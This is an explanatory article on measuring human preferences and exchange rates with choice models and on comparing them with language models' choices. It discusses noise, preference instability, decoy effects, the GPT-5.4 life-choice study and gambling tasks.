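The best predictor of a changed answer was how close the choice was. Boerstler and colleagues fitted weights to each person's choices and used them to compute the gap between the two patients' scores. On the hard questions, people were more consistent when the gap was larger (a correlation of 0.43). Haste doesn't seem to explain the changes, because people took longer over answers that went against their usual choice (13.7 seconds against 9.1 on one question). The number of features to compare doesn't seem to explain them either, since the patients in one of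 the easy questions differed on all five. Fixed weights with some randomness in each choice would produce roughly this pattern.

One of the hard questions also shows how an average can hide differences between people. Patient A would gain 10 years and had waited longer, while patient B would gain 20 years and be able to work more. As a group, participants chose A 53% of the time, which looks like indifference. Yet individuals gave their usual answer 86% of the time. If each person had been as undecided as the group average suggests, that figure would have been about 59% over 20 repetitions. The near-even split therefore came mostly from people who disagreed with one another and were fairly sure of their own view.

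To test whether the weights themselves changed, Boerstler and colleagues trained a separate predictor on each session and compared the predictions for every possible pair of patients. Predictors from two sessions with the same person agreed on 80% of pairs, and predictors for different people agreed on 73%. Predictors trained on answers generated from a fixed rule agreed on 89%. The researchers take the gap between 80% and 89% as evidence that people change how they decide.

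That conclusion is too strong, because the fixed rule had no choice noise. Someone with steady weights who wavers on close choices will also answer slightly differently in each session, so the predictors will differ too. A fairer benchmark would be an artificial chooser with the person's own weights and noise. The small gap between 80% and 73% also understates how consistent people are across sessions. The predictors used to compare different people each learned from all of one person's sessions, while those used to compare one person's sessions each learned from a single session and so contained more error.

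### Evidence that some weights move

A larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), gives better evidence of real change. It put similar questions to 404 people who completed three to five sessions. They went against their usual answers 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the question, and again mostly on close calls. Predictors trained on sessions further apart in time agreed less with each other. The correlation between agreement and elapsed time was only −0.12, but random noise in choices made with fixed weights can't easily explain it, because such noise should cause as much disagreement after one day as after ten.

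Keswani and colleagues grouped people by the consistency of their answers and of the predictors fitted to each session. In one group of 55 people, the answers were inconsistent but the predictors were fairly steady, as one would expect from noise around fixed weights. In another group of 153, both were inconsistent, and the importance of the patients' features appeared to shift between sessions. Some of these people may just have given noisier answers, which also make the fitted weights vary. The measure of shift can't distinguish noise from real change, because it adds up the changes between sessions and so can only grow.

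The predictors' errors are more informative. In three of four comparisons for those 153 people, a predictor trained on one session made more mistakes the further ahead it had to predict. If people's weights had been fixed and their noise steady, the error rate would have stayed flat. So at least some people's weights probably changed within two weeks.

Others came to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues point out that these people may have grown tired or worked out what mattered to them. An AI system meant to follow their considered views should ignore the change in the first case and adopt it in the second, but the choices look the same in both.

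### Attitudes to risk in different games

The kidney experiments used the same kind of question throughout, but research on risk has tested whether people's weights carry over from one kind of question to another. Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, gave 1,507 adults in Basel and Berlin 39 measures of risk-taking. Some were questionnaires about how willing people were to take risks, and others covered risky habits such as smoking. The rest came from eight behavioural tasks, most of which paid real money. In one, players earn a little for each pump of a virtual balloon, but lose that balloon's earnings if it bursts. Six months later, 109 of the participants repeated all the measures.

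| Kind of measure | Average correlation with other measures of the same kind | Average correlation with itself six months later |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaires | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| Risky habits | 0.18 | 0.65 |
| Behavioural tasks | 0.08 | 0.46 |

People who took more risks than others in one task were hardly more likely to do so in another. Noise explains part of this, because two noisy measures can't correlate strongly even if they measure the same thing. The standard correction divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two retest correlations. Using the averages in the table, this gives 0.08 / 0.46, or about 0.17, which is still weak. Frey and colleagues corrected each pair of measures separately, and the gap between the tasks and the other measures remained.

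They also extracted a general factor, a single score that captures what many of the measures have in common. People's scores on this factor six months apart had a correlation of 0.85, so people seem to have a steady attitude to risk. But the factor explained little or nothing of how people behaved in the tasks, which economists usually use to recover risk preferences. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, which covers 358 risk measures, likewise found behavioural measures considerably less stable than questionnaires.

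Questionnaire answers may be steady partly because people's self-image is steady. Someone who believes they are cautious will say so every time, however they behave. Frey and colleagues reply that in research on impulsivity, people's descriptions of themselves correlate at about 0.5 with descriptions by people who know them, compared with about 0.1 for behavioural tasks. This makes it unlikely that the questionnaires measure only self-image, but they don't measure how much money someone would give up to avoid a gamble.

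*The risk elicitation puzzle* (Pedroni, Frey and colleagues, 2017) looked more closely at six of the tasks. Compared with a player who maximises average winnings, nobody was risk-seeking in the balloon game, but 79% of people were in a card game where each card could add to a player's winnings or end the round with a loss. Correlations between people's rankings in different tasks ranged from 0.06 to 0.34.

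Steady weights might still have explained this inconsistent behaviour, so Pedroni and colleagues fitted a choice model, prospect theory, to three of the tasks. Its loss aversion parameter measures how much a loss counts relative to an equal gain. The median was 1.36 in one set of lotteries and 1.64 in another. In the card game it was 0.43, which would mean that losses counted less than half as much as gains. Individuals' parameters from different tasks barely correlated, and prospect theory was the best-fitting model in all three tasks for only 17% of people.

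It is hard to believe that most people dislike losses in lotteries but hardly mind them in cards. The players may have followed some strategy in the card game that prospect theory doesn't describe. If so, the choice model is misspecified, and people's underlying preferences could still be steady. But a researcher with only the fitted parameters still couldn't use those from one task to predict the other.

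Errors can also look like differences in preference. Suppose a person truly prefers the safe option in eight of ten choices between a safe and a risky option. If they answer at random half the time, they will choose the safe option 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 5 = 6.5 times on average and seem less risk-averse than they are. On another list of ten choices, where they prefer the safe option only twice, the same error rate raises the count to 3.5 and makes them seem more risk-averse than they are. The meta-analysis *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences* considers this as an explanation for why some studies link higher cognitive ability to more risk aversion and others to less.

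Holzmeister and Stefan (2020), in *The risk elicitation puzzle revisited*, write that researchers haven't agreed on which method gives the most accurate estimates for individuals. *Context matters* found that estimates of risk aversion depended much more on the method than on the utility formula, and recommended measuring risk aversion in the same kind of decision the researcher wants to explain. The advice is sensible, but following it gives up the main advantage that weights were supposed to have over match rates.

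### Constructed when asked or discovered with practice

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offer a more radical explanation, that people often construct preferences when asked for them. On this view, the traveller works out what an hour is worth only when asked, using what the question brings to mind, such as the fare or a tiring journey last week. A different question brings other things to mind and produces a different value.

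Their best-known evidence is the preference reversal, which they reported in 1971. Suppose one bet offers a 90% chance of $10 and another a 20% chance of $50. In cases like this, many people choose the first bet but ask a higher price for the second. Someone who prices the first bet at $8 and the second at $12 should prefer the second bet to $10 in cash, and $10 in cash to the first bet. Yet they choose the first bet over the second, so their preferences form a circle, which no fixed set of scores can reproduce. A common explanation is that people pay more attention to the dollar amounts when naming a price and to the chance of winning when choosing. In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to eliminate the reversals by using real money, but the reversals persisted.

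The attraction effect, which Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto described in 1982, is difficult for choice models to handle even when people are only asked to choose. Suppose a slow train takes five hours and costs $100, a fast one takes three hours and costs $140, and a traveller picks the fast train with probability 0.60. The railway then adds a third train that takes three and a half hours and costs $150, making it both slower and more expensive than the fast train. Under the logit model, the new train takes passengers from both of the others, and the fast train's share falls to 0.44. In practice, adding such a decoy can raise the share of people who choose the option that beats it.

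No model that gives each option its own score, even a score with a random part, can explain that rise. Suppose the split between the fast and slow trains goes from 60/40 to 70/30 and nobody takes the decoy. An analyst who keeps the traveller's weight on money at 0.02 would then value an hour at about $41 instead of $30. But Shane Frederick and colleagues reported in 2014 that the effect often vanished when people saw pictures of the options instead of numbers. Researchers usually describe options to language models in numbers, so they should expect the effect in the human data they use for comparison.

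Plott later proposed that people do have consistent preferences but have to discover them. In his account, early answers to an unfamiliar question reflect confusion and impulse. Practice, feedback and real consequences then bring choices closer to what people want. If so, reversals among beginners don't show that there are no steady preferences to recover. The people in the kidney study who relied on fewer features over time may have been discovering their preferences in this way, although they got no feedback and their choices were hypothetical.

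Growing consistency isn't enough to confirm Plott's view, because people can become consistent around an arbitrary starting point. In the experiment where the digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec also found that nearly everyone offered more for the better of two wines. The bids were sensibly ordered, although their level was partly arbitrary. A better test would start two similar groups from different arbitrary prices and give both plenty of practice. The groups' valuations should converge if people discover preferences, but remain apart if each group only stays consistent with where it began.

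Both views may be right about different choices. A commuter who has bought the same ticket for years has had the practice that Plott requires, and has probably learned whether saving an hour is worth the fare. Most people in a kidney study have never had to make the kind of decision being studied.

### The reasons behind a preference

Some critics argue that even steady preferences would be the wrong thing to recover. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) say that a preference is only an ordering of options, which people derive from values and reasons that the ordering leaves out. Suppose a traveller pays for the fast train to have dinner with the children. The traveller's choices may imply that saving an hour is worth $30, but in the week the children are away, the traveller will take the slow train. An observer could predict this from the reason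 for the earlier choices, but not from the $30 figure alone.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that some values have no exchange rate. They imagine a person who must either stay in a democracy and risk severe poverty or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. This person may neither prefer one option nor regard the two as equally good. If they were exactly indifferent, adding $100 to one option should decide the choice, but it probably wouldn't. A logit model can't represent this, and would treat an even split in such choices as a tie between two scores.

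Their third argument is that preferences change. People learn, reflect and sometimes deliberately take up new values, and they also adapt to bad circumstances by wanting less. An AI system that aims to satisfy someone's preferences has to use either the old ones or the new ones, and the preferences themselves don't determine which. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) makes the related criticism that methods for training language models on human preferences treat those preferences as uniform and static. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead have AI systems follow standards suited to their role, such as those of a good assistant, which the people affected would agree on.

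The best reply comes from their own paper. They accept that in narrow decisions without sharp dilemmas, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, people are usually willing to weigh time against comfort and quality against cost, and that a single score can then represent their preferences. The argument is therefore much stronger against weights for kidney allocation than against weights for train tickets. An assistant that knows all about the family dinner still has to decide how much to pay to get the traveller home for it, so it needs an exchange rate between money and time. Reasons can explain why that rate changes, and a better choice model could include whether the children are at home.

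### An average that describes nobody

Even if each person's weights were steady, using a single set of weights for everyone could still mislead. Suppose half of a population values an hour at $10 and the other half at $50. The average is $30, but nobody values an hour at that amount. The table gives the probability of paying to save two hours, assuming everyone has a weight of −0.02 per dollar.

| Price of saving two hours | $10 group | $50 group | Both groups together | Traveller who values an hour at $30 |
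|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| $40 | 0.40 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| $90 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| $140 | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.17 |

The last two columns are almost the same. A language model that behaved like the $30 traveller would come close to the population's choice shares at every price. It would also look right to a researcher who fitted one set of weights to everyone's pooled answers. But an agent that valued an hour at $30 would serve everybody badly. It would spend $40 to save two hours for people who value them at $20, and refuse to spend $90 to save two hours for people who value them at $100.

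Asking each person repeatedly reveals the two groups. Over 20 offers at $90, a member of the $10 group would pay about 4 times and a member of the $50 group about 11 times. If all travellers valued an hour at $30, each would pay about 7 times. Researchers can then fit weights to each person separately, or use a choice model in which the weights vary across people. With only one answer from each person, they would have to rely on the small differences in the table.

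### Comparing an AI with a moving benchmark

Interpreting a gap between human and AI weights requires knowing how much the human weights vary from one measurement to the next. Suppose the same people value an hour at $24 one week and $36 the next. A language model that values it at $33 is indistinguishable from them on these data, while one that values it at $60 is not. A researcher who had measured the people only in the first week would have reported a $9 gap for the first model, without knowing that the people's own valuations differ by $12 between weeks.

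When human weights change with the task, even the direction of the gap between a model and people can change. A language model with a loss aversion of 1, meaning it counted gains and losses equally, would look less loss averse than the median person in Pedroni and colleagues' lotteries, but more loss averse than the median person in their card game. Giving the model and the people the same task makes the comparison fair, but the result applies only to that task.

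A researcher can also compare how people's weights and a model's change when an option is added. A decoy train might raise people's apparent value of an hour from $30 to $41 while a language model's stays at $30. This difference would count against using the model to forecast ticket sales, but not against using it to give advice.

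## When the two tests disagree

If a decoy changes people's choices but not a language model's, a researcher can see this in the choice shares without fitting a preference model. Comparing the values of an hour fitted to each set of choices is only a way to interpret the difference. Preference recovery never has more evidence than choice matching, because both start from the same choices.

If an AI picks every option on a set of questions with the same probability as people do, fitting weights to those choices will give the same weights for both, apart from sampling error. This is true even if the choice model is misspecified, in which case both get the same wrong weights. However, the choices must match at the level at which the weights are fitted. An AI that reproduces only a population's overall choice shares will get the right pooled weights, but not necessarily the right weights for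 any one person.

Matching preferences don't guarantee matching behaviour. Model A had the traveller's exchange rate but much less noise in its choices, so it chose differently. Two choosers can even have all the same estimated weights and still choose differently, if the choice model describes one of them badly. Suppose a researcher offers a person and an AI the chance to save two hours for $20, $40 or $60, with each price offered equally often.

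| Price | Person pays | AI pays | Logit model fitted to either |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| $40 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| $60 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

The logit model fits the person perfectly and the AI badly, but it gives both the same weight on money and the same value of an hour, $20. Its weights here depend only on how often a chooser pays and the average price of the offers the chooser accepts. The person and the AI both pay half the time, at an average price of about $35, so the weights don't reflect the AI's odd reluctance to pay $40.

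Recovered weights therefore rest on the same choice data plus added assumptions. Those assumptions are worth making only if the weights let a researcher summarise thousands of choices in a few numbers, or predict the response to an offer nobody has seen.

### Small mismatches and coarse scores

No real AI matches people exactly, and a close match guarantees much less than an exact one. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, work out how replacing human answers with AI ones affects an estimate. In a linear regression, which fits a straight line to the choices, the error in an attribute's weight depends on how the mismatches vary with that attribute. If the AI is wrong by the same amount at every price, the weight on price is still right. The table gives the probability of accepting an offer at two prices.

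| | At $20 | At $60 | Change per extra dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.70 | 0.30 | −1.00 points |
| AI that accepts too often | 0.75 | 0.35 | −1.00 points |
| AI that is too sensitive to price | 0.75 | 0.25 | −1.25 points |

Both AIs miss by five percentage points on both questions, but only one has the wrong weight on price. The error in that weight can be much larger when prices vary little. If the prices were $38 and $42, people would accept with probabilities of 0.52 and 0.48. An AI that missed by five points in opposite directions could accept with probabilities of 0.47 and 0.53, and would seem to prefer paying more.

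Ludwig and colleagues prove that AI answers can safely replace human ones in every possible estimate only if they reproduce the human answers exactly. They propose collecting human answers to a random sample of the questions, measuring how the mismatches vary with each attribute, and subtracting the result. They tested this on sorting bills in the US Congress by topic. With human labels for only 250 of 5,000 bills, the correction removed nearly all of the bias and gave more precise estimates than the 250 human labels alone. The same calculation applies to simulating people, although simulated answers are harder to check than bill topics.

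A matching score can also be too coarse to detect a wrong weight. In a conjoint experiment, people choose between profiles, such as two candidates for office, whose attributes the researcher varies at random. Hung, Midha and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences*, had five language models repeat six published conjoint studies. They counted how often the chosen profiles had each attribute, and on this measure every model matched people in all 13 versions of the experiments. No model passed a separate test of how closely its choices matched those of individuals. The models usually got the direction of an attribute's effect right, but their errors in its size often exceeded five percentage points, about the size of a typical human effect in such experiments.

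The test they all passed was lenient. Suppose that, with human participants, being a woman raises a candidate's chance of being chosen from 47.5% to 52.5%, so women make up 52.5% of the chosen candidates. If the effect is five times as large in a language model, from 37.5% to 62.5%, women will make up 62.5% of the candidates it chooses. These two results are 0.07 apart on the distance measure that Hung and colleagues used, and anything below 0.3 counts as a match. Their findings don't contradict the guarantee for exact matches, because the models matched people only after averaging over everything else in the profiles.

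### Choosing between two lives

In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) applied both tests to the same choices and found that they ranked two versions of one language model in opposite orders. The researchers wanted to know how people weigh income against a longer life or an easier job. Wages in dangerous jobs are poor evidence for this, because these jobs differ from safe ones in many other ways and people are bad at judging small risks of death. So the researchers wrote 28 short biographies and asked Americans to read them in pairs and choose the life they would prefer for themselves. One biography describes a folk musician from Knoxville who tours with her brothers, collects cowboy boots, never marries and dies of meningitis.

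In each biography, the researchers randomly varied the person's income, year of birth and age at death, which ranged from 60 to 90. Some versions also included a sentence about hardship at work or about good health. In March and April 2025, they collected 31,272 choices from about 3,000 people. Most of the analysis uses 29,748 of these, weighted to resemble the adult population.

They gave the same pairs to GPT-5.4, then OpenAI's leading model, and told it that it was an adult American. It had to answer immediately with a single letter in one version and could reason first in the other. The researchers collected its answers before publishing the human results, so it could not have learned those results in training.

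The choices covered 21,270 different pairs of lives, with fewer than two human answers per pair. That is too few to estimate people's choice probabilities for each pair separately. A choice model avoids this problem by assuming that the same weights apply across pairs, so its extra assumptions allow a comparison that choice matching can't make here.

### Noise, disagreement and accuracy

Since each life in a pair was about equally likely to be chosen, the correlation between two sets of choices is roughly the share of pairs on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree.

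| Choices compared | Correlation | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| One person and another | 0.217 | 61% |
| A person and the same person four weeks later | 0.489 | 74% |
| A person and GPT-5.4 without reasoning | 0.326 | 66% |
| A person and GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 0.356 | 68% |
| GPT-5.4 without reasoning, asked twice | 0.832 | 92% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning, asked twice | 0.876 | 94% |

GPT-5.4 predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. The model may have learned what most people want, or its answers may only have been more consistent than the average person's. To separate these explanations, Abdel Haq and colleagues used four correlations for each version of the model: between two people's answers, between one person's two answers, between the model's two answers, and between the model's answer and a person's.

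They assume that everybody has a fixed preference in each pair, but chooses at random some fraction n of the time. Two answers from the same person both follow the preference with probability (1 − n)². Otherwise at least one answer is random, and the two agree only by chance, which adds nothing to the correlation. Therefore

(1 − n)² = 0.489, so n = 0.30

People behave as if they answered at random 30% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.4 without reasoning and 6% with it.

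People agree with each other less often than they agree with themselves, so their preferences must differ. With a further assumption about how disagreement varies from pair to pair, the gap between 0.489 and 0.217 implies that on average 20% of people truly prefer the less popular life.

The last step estimates how well the language model knows what the majority prefers:

correlation with a person = accuracy × (1 − human noise) × (1 − model noise) × (1 − 2 × minority share)

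If GPT-5.4's underlying choice always matched the majority's preference, but it answered immediately and with its actual noise, its correlation would be 0.70 × 0.91 × 0.59 = 0.38. Its actual correlation was 0.326, so its accuracy was about 0.326 / 0.38 = 0.86. With reasoning, the accuracy was 0.92. The formula treats the remaining pairs as guesses, half of which would be right, so GPT-5.4's underlying choice would match the majority in about 93% of pairs without reasoning and 96% with it. Both accuracy estimates have standard errors of about 0.12, so neither is distinguishable from perfect accuracy.

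Given these figures, a model that always predicted the majority's preference would agree with people 71% of the time. This is the highest possible score (the noise ceiling) for a model with no information about the individual, and GPT-5.4's 68% is close to it. A model given each person's own preference would reach 85%.

The version that reasons is slightly better at matching people's choices. Reasoning raised the correlation with people by 0.030, about three times the standard error of the difference, and less than a third of that gain came from lower noise.

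### Better agreement, worse exchange rates

To recover preferences, Abdel Haq and colleagues ran the same regression on people's choices and on GPT-5.4's. The regression estimates a weight for each attribute, which measures how much it affects the choice, and uses the logarithms of income and length of life. The table gives GPT-5.4's weights as multiples of people's.

| Attribute | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
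|---|---|---|
| Income | 1.27 | 0.89 |
| Length of life | 1.84 | 2.02 |
| Avoiding hardship at work | 0.87 | 1.56 |

Neither version's weights are a constant multiple of people's, so the gap isn't only due to noise. The next table gives the exchange rates as multiples of the human ones.

| Exchange rate | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a longer life in income | 1.84 / 1.27 = 1.45 | 2.02 / 0.89 = 2.27 |
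| Value of avoiding hardship in income | 0.87 / 1.27 = 0.69 | 1.56 / 0.89 = 1.75 |
| Value of a longer life in hardship avoided | 1.84 / 0.87 = 2.11 | 2.02 / 1.56 = 1.29 |

Abdel Haq and colleagues measured, in income, how much GPT-5.4 and people value a longer life and avoiding hardship. Both of the model's values were further from people's when it reasoned. With reasoning, it valued a longer life 127% more than people did and avoiding hardship 75% more. Without reasoning, it valued a longer life 45% more and avoiding hardship 31% less.

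The estimates are uncertain, and only the gap of 127% is statistically distinguishable from zero. The standard errors of the gaps for a longer life are 44 percentage points with reasoning and 24 without, and for hardship they are 48 and 18.

Comparing the two versions with each other is more informative because uncertainty about people's valuations doesn't affect the comparison. GPT-5.4 valued a longer life 57% more with reasoning than without, a difference of about three standard errors. Since both versions overvalued it, the version without reasoning is almost certainly closer to people. The result for hardship is weaker because the two versions erred in opposite directions. If people value avoiding hardship 22% more than the survey estimate, which is within one standard error, both versions are equally far off.

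The last row of the table, which Abdel Haq and colleagues don't report, reverses the ranking. When the exchange is between a longer life and an easier job, the version that reasons is much closer to people. So part of its error was specific to income, which it gave too little weight. A government deciding how much to spend on safer roads needs the exchange rate between longer life and money, so the version without reasoning is still the better guide for that purpose.

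Abdel Haq and colleagues also estimated how much people and GPT-5.4 valued each of the 28 biographies as a whole, apart from the details that varied. The model's values accounted for 84% of the variation in people's values without reasoning, but only 58% with it. A wrong weight on income would rescale all 28 values together and leave these percentages unchanged, so reasoning must also have changed how the model valued relationships, careers or other parts of the stories.

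### Why reasoning might improve only one score

Abdel Haq and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps a model focus on the most striking features of a story, which is often enough to predict the choice. Weighing income against length of life may depend more on intuition, because every story has both and the stories differ only in how much of each.

Their results for other OpenAI models support part of this explanation. The gaps in the table are relative to people's valuations in income.

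| Model | Correlation with people | Longer life | Avoiding hardship |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, reasoning | 0.356 | +126% | +75% |
| o3, reasoning | 0.356 | +42% | +76% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.329 | −31% | −31% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.326 | +44% | −32% |
| o4 mini, reasoning | 0.295 | +21% | +65% |
| GPT-4o | 0.279 | −5% | +20% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.268 | −51% | −45% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.259 | −72% | +34% |

(The figures for GPT-5.4 differ by a point from those above because they come from unrounded weights.)

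As the explanation predicts, all three models that reasoned put far too much weight on hardship, which appears as a conspicuous sentence in some stories and not in others. But o3 and o4 mini didn't overvalue a longer life any more than GPT-5.4 did without reasoning, so reasoning doesn't always distort that trade-off.

Another possible explanation is the order of the stories. Which story came first slightly influenced people's choices. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 leaned the opposite way, about five times as strongly. With reasoning, it leaned the same way as people, 1.7 times as strongly. A preference for one position lowers agreement with people because it has nothing to do with the lives described. It should hardly affect the exchange rates, because the researchers randomised the order and gave it its own term in the regression.

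The published table gives order effects only relative to people's, but its standard errors suggest that position shifted GPT-5.4's immediate answers by at least ten percentage points. If position alone decided one pair in ten, removing its influence would raise the correlation with people from 0.326 to 0.326 / 0.9 = 0.36, the same as the model achieved with reasoning. The true gain would probably be smaller, because position matters most when a model is nearly undecided, and people tend to be divided on those pairs too. In a check on GPT-4o, swapping the stories changed the model's probabilities by about 11 percentage points when it was fairly sure and by 28 when it was close to indifferent.

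Another experiment fits this account. Abdel Haq and colleagues told GPT-5.4 each respondent's age, sex, marital status and number of children, as well as their attitudes to money, work, risk and a long life. Without reasoning, the model's order effect fell by more than half and its correlation with people rose from 0.326 to 0.356, while its exchange rates changed little. When they gave only the demographic facts, the order effect and the correlation barely changed. This isn't proof, because the attitudes may also have helped by revealing what each person wanted. Asking about every pair in both orders and averaging the answers would settle the question.

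GPT-4o is an example of the opposite split. Its exchange rates were the closest to people's, but it agreed with people less than most other models did. When asked the same question twice, it gave the same answer only 80% of the time, which made it nearly as inconsistent as people. Its estimated accuracy about the majority's preference was 0.87, slightly higher than that of GPT-5.4 without reasoning. With GPT-5.4's low noise, its correlation with people would have been about 0.33 instead of 0.279, so its low agreement is a poor reason to doubt its exchange rates. They may still have been close partly by luck, since the table contains 16 of them and the standard errors are large.

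### Gambling tasks with a best strategy

A choice between two lives has no correct answer, but in some other tasks, certain strategies earn more than others. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared people and language models on tasks of this kind. The participants were 360 people at two universities in Xi'an, with an average age of 19. The study tested five language models that newer ones have since replaced: GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1.

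In the Iowa Gambling Task, a player repeatedly draws from four decks of cards. Decks A and B pay well on each draw but carry penalties that outweigh the gains. Decks C and D pay less on each draw but produce a net gain. C and D are equally good in the long run, although D's penalties are rarer. Players have to learn all this over 80 rounds.

All five language models outscored people. In the last ten rounds, people drew from the good decks, C and D, 62% of the time, compared with 71% for GPT-4o and at least 95% for the other models. People used C and D about equally, but Claude took 88% of its cards from D and o4-mini took 80% from C.

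Li and colleagues then fitted a model of learning to both sets of choices. A gain of x points has a subjective value of x^α, and a loss of x points has a value of −λ × x^α. After each round, the player's estimate of a deck is updated:

new estimate = A × old estimate + value of the latest outcome, if it came from this deck

The player tends to choose the deck with the highest estimate, and does so more reliably when a fourth parameter, c, is larger. The table gives average values.

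| Parameter | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| A, "learning rate" | 0.71 | 0.86 to 0.99 |
| α, sensitivity to outcomes | 0.32 | 0.82 to 0.95 |
| λ, loss aversion | 1.10 | 0.72 to 1.87 |
| c, choice consistency | 0.41 | 0.41 to 0.90 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the language models learned faster, were more sensitive to outcomes and chose less randomly. They also report greater loss aversion in every model except GPT-4o, though the difference was tiny for Claude and Gemini.

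### What the parameters add

The faster learning was already visible in the choices, where the language models' share of good cards rose 1.2 to 2.7 times as fast as people's. The parameter called the learning rate measures how much of the past a player retains, not how fast the player improves. At 0.71, an outcome keeps only 3% of its influence after ten rounds, while at Gemini's 0.99 it keeps 88%. This difference may have come from the set-up, since the prompt listed every earlier choice and result for the language models, whereas people saw the latest result and a running total. Giving people the same list would test this.

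The difference in randomness was also visible in the choices, but c, the parameter that measures it, can be misleading. Gemini's average c was the same as people's, although Gemini chose the good decks far more reliably. This is because c multiplies the estimates of the decks, and those estimates grow when a player forgets little. If a player keeps drawing from a deck that always pays the same, the estimate levels off at 1 / (1 − A) times the value of one payment, which is 3.4 times for people and 76 times for Gemini. So c has the same scale problem as a raw weight in the logit model.

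People and GPT-4o also differ in their sensitivity to outcomes, α, which the deck counts don't show. A loss ten times as large counts only about twice as much with people's α, but about nine times as much with GPT-4o's. This implies that changing the size of the penalties should affect GPT-4o more than people. When Li and colleagues reran GPT-4o with all scores halved or doubled, it still preferred deck D, but they didn't test whether the fitted parameters could predict its new choices.

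Another of their tasks produced a parameter that mostly repeats information already in the choices. In the Cambridge Gambling Task, a coin is hidden in one of ten boxes, some red and some blue. The player sees how many there are of each colour, guesses the colour of the right box and bets part of their points. The language models almost always guessed the more common colour, which is the best strategy. People did so less reliably. Li and colleagues fitted a parameter for how much players exaggerate the odds. Its average was between 4.3 and 5.0 for the language models, compared with 2.9 for people. They conclude that language models see likely events as more likely than they are.

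But the largest value they allowed for the parameter was 5. In their formula, this parameter determines both how often a player guesses the more common colour and how likely the player thinks that colour is. A player who always guesses the more common colour will push the parameter toward its limit, whatever they believe. With six red boxes and four blue ones, a value of 5 implies that the player thinks red has an 88% chance, but a player who knows the chance is 60% should also guess red every time.

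The bets are better evidence of differences between people and the models. People bet more as the odds improved, while o4-mini and DeepSeek bet about 90% of their points whatever the odds. The language models were not always less random than people when betting. Three of the five scored lower than people on the consistency parameter for bets, although that parameter has a scale problem too.

In the third task, players sort cards by a hidden rule that changes without warning. Li and colleagues report that people and GPT-4o differed in sensitivity to reward by almost 19 standard deviations. The averages were 0.9974 and 0.9997. The difference looks large in standard deviations only because the fitted values hardly varied from person to person.

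Examining choices closely can sometimes reveal more than fitted parameters do. In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, Horowitz and Plonsky (2025) studied repeated gambles with feedback. On average, language models showed some of the same biases as people, such as giving too little weight to rare events. Finer patterns in the choices showed that the models developed these biases differently from people, a difference that comparing only the averages would have missed.

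### Reading the four combinations

The language models in the gambling tasks differed from people in both their choices and their fitted parameters. One likely cause is that the models were trying to earn as many points as possible, as Li and colleagues had told players to do. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) found that models trained to reason tend toward maximising the expected payoff, while conversational models respond more to how a question is presented and sometimes deviate from the maximum in human-like ways. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) likewise found that models that reason maximise expected gains when given no explicit instructions about the task. Asking the models to predict what a typical person would do might have produced different choices and parameters.

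When exchange rates match but choices don't, noise and position are the first things to check, but differences between people can cause the same pattern. In *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation*, Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona (2026) used language models to repeat a field experiment in which applicants chose between a standard office job and a more flexible one at various wages. As the wage gap changed, people moved gradually from one job to the other, but language models switched abruptly. A language model that switches at the wage gap where half of the applicants have switched has the right exchange rate for the typical applicant. It will still predict the wrong share of applicants choosing each job at most other wage gaps, because applicants differ in how much they value flexibility.

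When an AI's choices seem to match people's but its exchange rates don't, the choices may also differ in ways the matching score doesn't detect. One score used by Saxena and colleagues measures how often an AI's answer is more typical of people than a randomly chosen person's answer is. If 60% of people choose one option and 40% the other, an AI that always gives the popular answer scores 40%. An AI that gives each answer as often as people do scores only 0.6 × 0.4 = 24%. Saxena and colleagues therefore also measure how closely the full distribution of the AI's answers matches people's.

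In the table, an AI passes choice matching if its choices come about as close to people's as noise allows. It passes preference recovery if its exchange rates agree with people's and the estimates are precise enough to detect a difference that matters. Passing both tests is the best result, but an AI whose preferences are very different from people's can also pass both if price and time move together in the questions.

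| Choice matching | Preference recovery | Likely cause | Follow-up test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | The AI makes similar trade-offs, or the questions can't tell different trade-offs apart | Vary the attributes independently, then change a price or rule and predict both sets of choices in advance |
| Pass | Fail | The score is too coarse, or small mismatches vary with an attribute | Compare choice probabilities at each level of each attribute |
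| Fail | Pass | The AI has a different amount of noise, favours a position, or varies less than people do | Repeat questions to the same people and the AI, and swap the order of the options |
| Fail | Fail | The AI is maximising a payoff, has different information, or wants different things | Give both the same information, and ask the AI to predict people instead of choosing for itself |
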